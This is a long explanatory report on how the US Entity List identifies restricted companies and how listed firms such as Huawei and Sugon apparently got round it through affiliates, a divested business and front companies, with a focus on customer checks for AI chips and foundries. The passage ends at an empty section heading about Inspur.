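# How listed companies get round the US Entity List, and what this means for customer checks on computing power

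## What the Entity List is and how it identifies a company

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department added 13 entities to its Entity List, by the law firm Baker McKenzie's count, to restrict two Chinese developers of AI chips and their affiliates. If either developer had founded another subsidiary a week later, the listing would not have covered it until officials found it and added its name.

The Entity List is a public register of foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals. Nobody may send them the goods specified in their entries without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that keeps the list and enforces US export controls. The list is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exports of commercial goods, including those with military uses. BIS first published it in February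 1997 to warn exporters about diversion (the movement of goods to an undeclared user or country) into programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last revised November 2025).

### How a company gets onto the list

An interagency panel, the End-User Review Committee, decides which names are on the Entity List. Its members come from the departments of Commerce (which chairs it), Defense, Energy and State, and where appropriate the Treasury. A majority can add a name, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, according to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025).

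The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has taken part in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The examples in the regulation, BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, include support for terrorism, certain dealings in conventional weapons, and obstruction of officials who come to check how a buyer is using its goods. A company can also qualify because its government persistently keeps those officials out, even if the company itself has done nothing. A listing is an administrative judgment about risk, not a court's finding that the company did something illegal. The company need not have broken any rule, and its conduct need not have involved American goods.

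A listed firm may ask the committee to remove it, but the restrictions stay in place while it waits. Some requests succeed. In November 2025, BIS took Arrow China Electronics Trade off the list and deleted six aliases from another company's entry after the committee reviewed further information. Arnold & Porter, which represented Arrow, describes the decision in *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025).

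### What a listing forbids, and to whom

Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications, most commonly with a presumption of denial. For many listed firms the requirement covers everything under the EAR, and for others only part of it. It applies whether the firm is the purchaser, an intermediary who receives the goods along the way, or the end user, so a listed firm cannot lawfully act as someone else's purchasing agent or freight forwarder for those items without a licence.

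Americans may still buy from a listed company, and banks may still wire money to it, as long as the payment has no connection to an unlawful export. But BIS advises caution in all dealings with listed companies.

The licence requirement applies to the goods, whatever the seller's nationality. The EAR cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country. A distributor in Malaysia that sells a US-made server to a listed firm in the same country needs the same licence as the manufacturer in California would.

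Goods made abroad also come under the rules if they contain more than a minimum share of controlled US parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims jurisdiction over some products with no American parts, if the maker used specified US technology or software, or if the factory or a major component of it is itself the product of such technology. For the Entity List, BIS applies this rule selectively, by attaching numbered footnotes to particular entries. The 13 entities that BIS named in *Entity List Additions* (2023) carry footnote 4, so a chip foundry outside the United States may need an American licence to supply them. For a company that designs chips but has no factory, that can matter more than losing access to American sellers.

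### Names, aliases and addresses

To comply, a seller compares the parties to a sale with the entries on the list. An entry gives a name, one or more addresses, and often some aliases, which carry the same restrictions as the main name. A listed firm that changes address stays listed, because the address ordinarily serves only to identify it.

When a customer nearly matches a listed firm, BIS recommends comparing the two firms' officers, lines of business and contact details. In one of its invented examples, a seller should treat "Suite 3, 4/F" and "Room 03, 4th Floor" in the same building as the same address. Sharing an address with a listed firm is a warning sign that the seller must look into. BIS can also list an address itself if it presents a high risk of diversion. A covered sale then needs a licence if any party to it uses that address, whatever the party's name.

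These measures work against a listed firm that orders under its own name or a thinly disguised version of it, but they are much less effective against a company with a new name, a new office and its own certificate of incorporation.

### The "legally distinct" standard

BIS has traditionally applied a listing only to the listed firm and any parts of it that are not separate legal entities. The listing has not covered legally distinct affiliates, such as parent companies, sister companies and subsidiaries, even subsidiaries that the listed firm wholly owns.

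Suppose a listed manufacturer in Beijing wants to buy ordinary American servers, too weak to fall under the special controls on AI chips. Its Shanghai branch cannot buy them without a licence, even if it trades under another name, because the branch and the manufacturer are the same legal person. Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore can buy them without a licence, even if the seller knows who owns it. BIS encourages sellers who know this to make sure that the subsidiary really is a separate entity and that the goods are not going on to the parent, but ownership alone does not create a licence requirement.

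It is less clear whether a listing covers a Malaysian sales office that the manufacturer never incorporated separately. In its 2025 account of the old standard, BIS extended a listing only to related entities in the same country. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* quotes the agency as saying that such an office used to fall outside the listing, unless BIS had named it or the exporter had information that the goods were meant for the Chinese firm. But the current FAQs define every branch as part of the listed firm, without mentioning borders. A cautious seller would assume that the office is covered.

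The Singapore subsidiary can't buy freely when it is buying for its parent. BIS warns that a company acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed firm is likely violating the regulations, whether or not the two are affiliated. A front company buys or trades in its own name on behalf of a hidden party. A shell company has little or no business of its own, so it can be used to hold assets or hide an owner, though many shells are lawful. BIS can also tell an individual exporter that it needs a licence to sell to a particular buyer because the buyer may be a front, without adding that buyer to the public list.

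BIS came to regard the "legally distinct" standard as too weak. It wrote in 2025 that listed firms could get round their listings by creating new foreign companies, and that it had spent substantial effort issuing repeated rules to add the affiliates it discovered. It introduced a 50 percent ownership rule that September but suspended it in November, which put the earlier standard back in force.

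### What a seller knew, or should have known

A seller who ships directly to a listed firm without a required licence breaks the rules even if no one checked the list. Civil liability is strict, so BIS need not prove fault. Criminal liability requires wilfulness, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog at New York University.

An order placed through an unlisted affiliate or a front looks lawful, because the seller does not see what would make it unlawful, such as the buyer's arrangement with someone else or a shipment out of the warehouse a month later. If sellers were liable for whatever a customer eventually did, few would sell abroad, but the controls would achieve little if sellers were liable only for what a customer admitted. The test in the regulations falls between the two and depends on the seller's knowledge. General Prohibition Ten, for example, bars anyone from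 proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

BIS defines "knowledge" broadly, to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts. The same definition covers "reason to know" and "reason to believe".

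In practice, the argument is usually about red flags, the warning signs that oblige an exporter to investigate before going ahead. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* contains the standard guidance. Its many examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer offering cash for an expensive machine that buyers normally finance, a customer turning down routine installation and training, and a freight forwarder appearing as the final destination. Two other examples concern successors to listed firms. In one, a new customer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed firm. In the other, a new customer asks for an item that the supplier had designed or modified for a customer now on the list.

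A seller who meets a red flag has to inquire, then weigh all the information again. The sale can proceed if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the seller should refrain or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application, because a seller that goes ahead may have "knowledge" in the legal sense. A firm cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask, which BIS calls self-blinding and usually treats as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can count as the knowledge of the whole company.

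Under the "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter has no duty to verify what a customer tells it unless there are red flags or another provision of the regulations expressly requires it. A front company with a plausible website, a suitable business and a normal order may therefore never prompt an inquiry. How well the knowledge test works depends on which facts the seller happens to learn.

### Name, ownership and headquarters

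A government can define a restricted party by something other than its name. An ownership test extends restrictions to any company that listed firms own above a set share. The US Treasury has long applied such a test to its main sanctions list, with a threshold of 50 percent, and it adds together the holdings of different sanctioned owners. If one sanctioned owner holds 30 percent of a company and another holds 25 percent, the company is generally blocked because their combined share is 55 percent.

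A headquarters test applies according to the country where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, whether or not the company is on the Entity List. The existing American example dates from October 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a licence requirement for sending advanced chips, or computers containing them, to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Sending these chips to China itself already required a licence. The new rule extended the requirement to Chinese companies in countries where other buyers needed no licence. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from setting up cloud services or servers abroad and training AI models there.

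Applied to some invented buyers of an advanced chip, the tests give these results:

| Buyer | Name (legally distinct standard) | Ownership (50 percent) | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed manufacturer in Beijing | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Its branch in Shanghai | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
| Singapore company, 30 percent owned by the manufacturer and 70 percent by local investors | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
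| Singapore company run by the manufacturer's former managers, with local owners | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Unlisted company in Shenzhen with no link to the manufacturer | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |

The headquarters test is the broadest because it does not depend on any judgment about the individual company. The Shenzhen firm in the last row needs a licence whatever its business. BIS wrote that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian and military institutions share technology, had made it much harder to tell which sales would serve only civil ends. It described its response as focused controls rather than broad ones on an entire country. The controls are focused in that they cover only advanced chips and the computers that contain them, though they apply to every company headquartered in China. Neither of the Singapore companies with local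 owners falls under any of the tests, but both should raise red flags, because BIS counts a significant minority holding by a listed firm as a red flag, and overlapping management as another.

The test also leaves a good deal undefined. When BIS issued it, BIS asked the public how to define a headquarters and whether exporters could get the information they would need. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, absorbed the test's requirement for the most powerful chips. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that scheme's new requirements, and exporters asked whether the 2023 test had lapsed too. BIS answered only a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) of 31 May, that the requirement remained in force wherever in the world the buyer was located.

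### Looking behind the customer

A seller can check a name against a list in seconds, but establishing ownership and headquarters takes know-your-customer (KYC) work, a banking term for checks on who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers of AI chips to check when the customer was incorporated, looking for companies founded after the first chip controls of October 2022. It also advises them to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, find out where the chips will be installed, and ask the data centre to attest that it has the power, cooling and space to run them. It treats a customer that will not disclose where its parent is headquartered as a red flag. Most of this is advice. The headquarters rule is binding, but the regulations do not prescribe these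 steps for complying with it.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), advises exporters to analyse beneficial ownership as well. The beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a company, perhaps through layers of other companies or a relative who holds the shares on paper. Identifying that person does not always settle the legal question, because the 2023 test refers to an ultimate parent *company*. It is not obvious how that wording applies if a Chinese citizen personally owns a firm headquartered in Singapore. Even so, the owner's identity may show the seller who the firm is really buying for.

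### Why the controls aim at computing power

Developers train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, on large numbers of specialised chips working together. Chips have to be made, shipped, housed and supplied with electricity, so they are easier for a government to control than algorithms or data, which people can copy. BIS said its 2022 controls targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese companies would need but that China did not make. It says its concern is military, because models trained on such chips could help to design weapons, guide military decisions and run surveillance.

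Some commenters on the 2022 rules doubted that the controls would have much effect. One cited research indicating that China's military systems mostly use older, domestically made chips, and expected China to develop better ones in time, at significant cost. BIS conceded that certain weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but maintained that the supercomputers used to design the most advanced weapons do. The aim has since broadened. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a progressive, if uneven, effort since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for both civilian and military frontier models.

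To control computing power, regulators have to measure it. The 2022 rules multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length of each operation in bits. Commenters objected that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operation", and BIS accepted the point. In October 2023 it substituted total processing performance (TPP), which rests on the same idea but defines how to count:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

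The factor of two is there because each step includes a multiplication and an addition. A chip that can carry out 150 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold for the strictest class of chip controls. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts, so a maker cannot lower the score by quoting the slowest mode. TPP can also be added across machines, so a thousand of these chips have a total TPP of 4.8 million, regardless of who owns them or which buildings they are in.

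The 2023 headquarters test governs where the chips go. A company that trains a model over a network, on chips that someone else bought and keeps, does not receive an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which BIS wrote in November of that year, was its first rule specifically for such customers.

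## Huawei: affiliates, a divested business and chips ordered through Sophgo

Huawei Technologies, a Shenzhen company that makes telecommunications equipment, phones and AI chips, has been on the Entity List since May 2019. BIS has also listed more than 150 Huawei affiliates by name. The criminal case that BIS cited when it listed Huawei largely concerned what Huawei had told its banks about Skycom, a small Hong Kong company.

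### Skycom and the banks

Skycom did business in Iran, which is under US sanctions. Huawei called Skycom an independent business partner. Prosecutors said it was a wholly owned subsidiary, and that Huawei misled banks about the relationship to obtain billions of dollars in credit and keep its access to dollar clearing, according to IANS's *US jury convicts Huawei of Iran sanctions violations* (2026).

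On paper, Huawei stopped owning Skycom in 2007, when one of its holding companies, Hua Ying Management, transferred its Skycom shares to Canicula Holdings, a company registered in Mauritius. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei controlled Canicula too. A bank that looked up Skycom's shareholder would have found Canicula, and would then have had to find out who controlled it. After press reports about Skycom's dealings in Iran, Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, met an HSBC banker in 2013 and described Skycom as a partner. In a 2021 agreement that spared her a trial, she conceded that this was untrue and that Huawei controlled Skycom. Huawei was not a party to that agreement and went to trial in Brooklyn in 2026.

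On 24 November 2026 the jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiring to steal trade secrets (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). It acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and of conspiring to obstruct justice. The prosecution called more than 60 witnesses and the defence 15. Part of the defence concerned the money trail, "or lack thereof", from the supposed Iranian unit (Law360, *Iran Money Trail Takes Center Stage At Huawei's RICO Trial*). The sanctions, bank fraud and money laundering convictions are against Huawei Technologies itself. The jury convicted three of its subsidiaries only of conspiracies to steal trade secrets and commit wire fraud.

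Huawei rejects the convictions and called the remaining charges "equally without legal or factual merit", IANS reported. Its lawyer, Brian Heberlig, said it would appeal, according to Inquisitr's *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but convicts it of bank fraud* (2026). He also argued that the jury had rejected the government's central narrative by acquitting on racketeering, because only that count had tied all the allegations together. The acquittal leaves the sanctions and bank fraud verdicts standing, and the jury could hardly have reached those without accepting most of the government's account of Skycom. The judge is due to sentence the companies on 14 September 2027. They face fines, forfeiture and restitution.

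### Three rounds of names

When BIS listed Huawei on 16 May 2019, no jury had heard the Skycom allegations. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites the indictment, which then had 13 counts, as an example of why officials had reasonable cause to believe that Huawei had acted against US interests. The listing covers every item subject to the US export rules, and licence applications face a presumption of denial.

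The same rule listed 68 affiliates in 26 destinations. BIS reasoned that their relationship with Huawei made them a significant risk, and that Huawei would otherwise try to use them to get round its own listing. It did not make individual accusations against them. Under the "legally distinct" standard, BIS had to name each affiliate, and 35 of the 68 were in mainland China. Sixteen of the names do not contain the word "Huawei". They include a small-loan company in Shenzhen, two companies in the British Virgin Islands, Shanghai Mossel Trade and Hua Ying, the former holder of the Skycom shares. A seller searching its customer records for "Huawei" would have missed all sixteen. Skycom, which had dissolved in 2017, is not among the 68.

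In August 2019 BIS added 46 more affiliates, 19 within Huawei's own entry and 27 under new entries, and added an alias and four addresses to Huawei's entry. A third round in August 2020 added another 38, many of them cloud computing companies, bringing the total to 152 affiliates in fifteen months. BIS could do this because most of these companies were openly part of Huawei, so its staff mainly had to find them. Listing affiliates does not cover a business that Huawei has sold or a customer with no visible link to Huawei.

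BIS also restricted Huawei's supply of chips in 2020. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, had been on the list since the first round, but it sent its designs to foundries, companies that manufacture chips for others, and the most important of these was in Taiwan. In May and August, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries abroad made for Huawei, and Huawei's phone business began to run short of processors.

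### The sale of Honor

Honor was Huawei's cheaper phone brand and shipped about 70 million phones a year, according to Huawei. In November 2020 Huawei announced that it had sold the whole business to a new company, Shenzhen Zhixin New Information Technology. The buyers were more than 30 Honor agents and dealers and a company owned by the Shenzhen city government. Huawei did not publish the price, which Reuters had reported a week earlier as 100 billion yuan, then about $15 billion. Huawei said it would keep no shares in the new company and take no part in managing it.

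Honor's access to parts changed almost at once. In January 2021 it said it had signed agreements with suppliers including Qualcomm, Intel, AMD, Samsung and Microsoft. Much else about the company stayed the same. George Zhao, who had run Honor inside Huawei, remained chief executive until January 2025, and many of the engineers came over from Huawei with him.

In August 2021, 14 Republican members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to put Honor on the Entity List. They argued that Huawei had sold the business to escape export controls, and that Honor gave China access to the technology Huawei had lost. The timing supports their claim about motive, and Huawei itself attributed the sale to a shortage of components. There were reasons to doubt the buyers' independence. Phone dealers that depend on one manufacturer are not clearly at arm's length from it, and the government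 of Huawei's home city owned part of the buyer. Nearly all of Honor's senior managers had also worked at Huawei, which a seller today would have to treat as a red flag.

But selling a business because of sanctions is not evasion if the seller really gives it up. When Huawei sold Honor, it lost the revenue, the brand and the customers, and gained a competitor in its home market. If a company stayed under suspicion as long as it employed people who had once worked for a listed firm, almost no buyer could take over such a business, and the listed firm would have a strong reason to keep it. The critics also relied on Honor's origins and owners, and did not point to goods that had passed from Honor to Huawei.

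The *Washington Post* reported in September 2021 that US officials were also split over adding Honor to the Entity List, with staff from the Pentagon and the Energy Department in favour and staff from the Commerce and State Departments opposed. Adding a name takes a majority, so the tie left Honor off the list.

From the published facts, Honor looks like a real divestment, though its ownership is opaque. An ownership test would not change the result unless someone showed that the dealers were holding shares for Huawei. The headquarters test applies to Honor, a Shenzhen company, but not to the phone processors and software it wanted. Officials deciding whether to keep Honor off the list would need to know what happens to the parts, technology and profits after Honor receives them, and a share register does not record this.

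### Sophgo's orders at TSMC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. But Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor it sold as an alternative to Nvidia's, turned out to contain silicon that TSMC had made.

The customer on TSMC's books was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo was not on the Entity List. It ordered chips from TSMC as if they were its own products, according to an August 2026 letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China. The letter dates the diversion to 2023 and 2024. TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a figure Moolenaar takes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. TSMC exported the dies unpackaged. A die is the bare piece of silicon that carries the circuit,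 and another company still has to mount it, often beside memory chips, before it can be used.

The arrangement came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched the chip that Sophgo had ordered, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of AI chips made with seven-nanometre or more advanced processes.

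Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies put the number at more than two million, citing government officials. Neither TSMC nor Huawei has confirmed a number. Dividing the $500 million by Heim's count gives about $170 a die, a plausible price for a large chip made with an older process. There would be fewer usable processors than dies, because some dies fail and the later Ascend 910C uses two of them.

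Even the lower figure was a large share of Huawei's supply. The House Select Committee on China said in December 2025 that available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip had been made in Taiwan and South Korea rather than in China.

Sophgo denied in October 2024 having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a "front company", and the match between the dies is strong physical evidence that chips Sophgo designed reached Huawei. The match does not establish who arranged this or what TSMC's staff knew. Claims about both remain allegations, because no court has ruled on them.

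### How the order got past the foundry

TSMC would have found no match however often it checked Sophgo's name against the Entity List. None of the published accounts mentions a Huawei shareholding in Sophgo, so tracing Sophgo's owners might not have helped either.

Unlike ordinary sellers, a foundry has the customer's design as a source of information. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made this chip for any company headquartered in China, since it was plainly for AI, and that the risk of diversion to a firm such as Huawei made this more pressing. On that view, TSMC needed only to establish that the chip was too powerful for the customer named on the order, and did not have to uncover a hidden buyer.

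In TSMC's defence, a foundry cannot read a chip's total processing performance directly from its layout, because the score depends on details of the finished chip that the designer knows better. Foundries with hundreds of customers have usually relied on what those customers told them about performance. BIS was concerned that some designers had misrepresented both the performance and the intended use of their chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. A customer that wants a restricted chip has a strong reason to lie, so asking the customer will fail in the cases that matter. This check failed with Sophgo, although TSMC had the design and was better placed than anyone except Sophgo to catch the problem.

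The distinction also matters for TSMC's liability. To show that TSMC broke the rules by supplying Huawei through an intermediary, BIS would probably have to argue about what TSMC knew or had reason to know. But if the chip needed a licence for every Chinese customer, an unlicensed shipment to Sophgo could break the rules whatever TSMC believed about Huawei, because civil liability is strict.

### The penalty for TSMC

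Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, so transactions worth $500 million could bring a fine of up to $1 billion. TSMC said it was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. In his letter of August 2026, Moolenaar still described the penalty as "potential".

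BIS has usually settled for much less than the maximum. In 2023 it imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, an American hard drive maker, for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei. The German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Seagate's penalty was a little over a quarter of the value of its sales, and Bosch's was half. Both companies sold to Huawei itself, so a check against the list should have stopped the sales. If BIS settled with TSMC at similar rates, the penalty would be roughly $140 million to $250 million.

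### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

In January 2025 BIS added due diligence procedures for foundries and for companies that package and test chips, in what lawyers and officials call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Alexandra Alper, a Reuters journalist, described the rule as a response to the Sophgo revelations.

Before the rule, a foundry could treat a chip as unrestricted if the designer's description gave no cause for concern. Under the rule, the foundry must presume that any logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometre node" or below is a restricted AI chip intended for data centres. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer ones. The presumption applies to the "front-end fabricator", which creates the circuits on the wafer, and to outsourced packaging and testing companies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End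 Fabricators* sets out the two definitions.

The rule as BIS first wrote it gave a foundry two main ways to overcome the presumption. One depends on who designed the chip. BIS publishes a list of approved designers, mostly large, well-known companies. Other designers can qualify as "authorized" if they are based in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. An authorized designer fills in a know-your-customer form for the foundry, and the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.

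The other way depends on the chip. The foundry itself, working outside China, or a packaging company approved by BIS has to package the die and confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises in 2027 and again in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that most AI processors need. The count is an approximation:

transistor count ≈ (transistors per square millimetre for that node) × (area of the die)

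At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a 100-square-millimetre phone processor has about 9 billion transistors and passes, while a 600-square-millimetre AI die has about 54 billion and fails. A foundry knows its own node and can measure the die, so it does not have to rely on what the designer says. The measure is crude, since a large chip with a harmless purpose would also fail, but a customer cannot change the result by filling in a form differently.

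The rule would have stopped Sophgo's order, or at least required TSMC to apply to BIS for a licence. Sophgo was not on the approved list and, as a Chinese company, could not have become an authorized designer. TSMC was exporting the dies unpackaged, so no approved packager had confirmed what they were. The presumption would still have applied even if nobody at TSMC had suspected a connection with Huawei.

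### A presumption without a clear licence requirement

A weakness in the rule's drafting was that it set out how foundries should classify a chip but left the worldwide licence requirement for chips in that class to the AI Diffusion Rule. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that BIS issued the two rules together. After BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, foundries could no longer be sure that a presumed AI chip needed a licence to go to a designer in, for example, Singapore.

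In June 2026 a bipartisan pair of senators urged the administration to stop foundries making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS's guidance of 31 May had covered sales of finished chips to such subsidiaries but had not mentioned the foundry rule. In July Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that BIS had inadvertently removed the requirement that made the foundry rule work. She noted that in June BIS had uploaded a further guidance document with "fdd-faqs" in its filename, then renamed the file without explanation. The document did not address foundries.

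Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that month that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. His statement does not help a foundry recognise a front company. Warren complained that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

Moolenaar, a Republican, wrote a milder letter that called the problem an ambiguity. He said that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and the other foundries were still following the rule, but he worried that a foundry might later adopt the looser reading or use it as a defence. He proposed that BIS either issue a clarification or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and give the foundry rule its own licence requirement. Neither letter identified a chip that had reached China through the gap, and Moolenaar asked BIS whether it had found any.

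### The November 2026 amendment

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same rule that restricts remote access to chips. It also narrowed the ways to overcome the foundry presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and the ways still open to them depend on where they are located or where their ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS said designers in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips would have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. This should give BIS oversight of companies from those places that use advanced factories in third countries.

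A chip's small size is therefore less likely to be enough for an unvetted Chinese designer. This removes some of the remaining room for deception, such as a packager confirming a false count. But it also affects a lot of ordinary business, because the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are about a decade old and manufacturers use them for phones, televisions and cars. Within days TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese chip designers, who now had to prove that their products did not break the US rules (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). Even a designer of television chips with no connection to Huawei could have its orders delayed.

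## Sugon and Inspur: a successor company and a renamed subsidiary

The server makers Nettrix and Aivres had links to listed companies that were much easier to find than Sophgo's link to Huawei, which TSMC might never have found by tracing Sophgo's owners. Former managers of Sugon, a listed Chinese supercomputer maker, founded Nettrix. Aivres is the new name of the former American subsidiary of Inspur, another listed Chinese company. Nettrix and Aivres both bought from Nvidia after Sugon and Inspur were listed, and the listings did not cover them.

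A server maker buys processors from companies such as Nvidia and Intel, builds them into machines with memory and networking equipment, and sells the machines to data centres. Listing a large server maker should therefore affect many of its customers, but only if no other company can take over the orders.

### Sugon and the founding of Nettrix

BIS added Sugon to the Entity List on 24 June 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (BIS, 2019) describes Sugon as one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Sugon had also publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its machines, according to the notice. Since the listing, sellers have needed a licence to send Sugon anything subject to the US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

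BIS also listed three chip companies because of their ownership: Higon, which was majority-owned by Sugon, and two companies in Chengdu in which Higon had stakes. In the same document, BIS updated the entry for China's National University of Defense Technology, which it had listed in 2015. The university had since bought goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list. BIS could therefore add subsidiaries and aliases once it knew about them, although it added this alias four years after first listing the university. Nettrix did not exist yet, so BIS could not add it.

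The *New York Times* reported in August 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded Nettrix within about six months after Sugon was added to the Entity List. Nettrix became one of China's largest makers of AI servers and worked with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, described a pattern in which sanctioned companies set up a new firm and run it until the US government catches up.

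Until October 2022, Nettrix could buy almost any server component that Sugon could not. The chip controls then cut off every company in China, including Nettrix, from the strongest AI chips. Nettrix could still buy weaker AI chips, ordinary server processors and software without the licence that Sugon needed. Being separate from Sugon therefore helped Nettrix most in its first three years.

The Entity List entries for Sugon and Nettrix contain some evidence of a connection. BIS later published 30 addresses for Nettrix, and one of them, No. 15 Haitai Huake Street in Tianjin, had appeared in Sugon's 2019 entry. The two companies also had addresses in the same Beijing software park, which is weaker evidence because a software park has many tenants. Nettrix's address in Kunshan, No. 88 Nansong Road, matches one for Suma Technology, which BIS says manufactured for Sugon.

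BIS did not say when Nettrix used the Tianjin address, and Nettrix's suppliers may not have had it on file. A supplier that did could have found the match by searching the Entity List for the street name. The address match and the overlap in management are both red flags under BIS's guidance.

### Nettrix's own listing

BIS listed Nettrix on 25 March 2025, five years and nine months after Sugon. *Additions to the Entity List* (BIS, 2025) says that Nettrix had taken part in developing Chinese exascale supercomputers and had provided "significant manufacturing capabilities" to Sugon, and it gives the same reasons for listing Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin. All four face a policy of denial, which is stricter than the presumption of denial that BIS had applied to Sugon. Supplying them with foreign-made chips that fall under the foreign direct product rule also requires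 a licence.

BIS did not mention who founded or owned Nettrix. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* went further than the published rule by reporting that the four companies had supplied Sugon with Intel and Nvidia hardware and Microsoft software. That allegation is more serious because supplying Sugon without a licence would itself break the rules. In the rule, BIS named no American supplier and did not accuse Nettrix of passing on such goods.

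Reporters could not immediately reach the newly listed companies for comment, according to *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units*, a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Nvidia declined to comment. China's foreign ministry condemned the listings, and the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the US government of using military issues as a pretext to politicise trade and technology.

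Nettrix and Honor both employed people from a listed firm. BIS says that Nettrix's manufacturing also served Sugon, whereas Honor's critics could not point to goods or technology going back to Huawei. The BIS finding is better evidence of a continuing relationship than the managers' careers, but it is an administrative finding, and BIS did not publish the facts behind it.

Routine checks would probably not have stopped the early sales. Nettrix's name was not on the list, and an ownership test would have caught it only if Sugon held a large share of the company, which BIS has not alleged. A supplier that noticed the founders' past would have had to ask questions, and Nettrix could truthfully have replied that it was a separate company. The supplier would have needed to find out who was commissioning the servers and where they went. A supplier could ask for that information as a condition of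 sale, but would have trouble verifying it inside China.

### Which Inspur had BIS listed?

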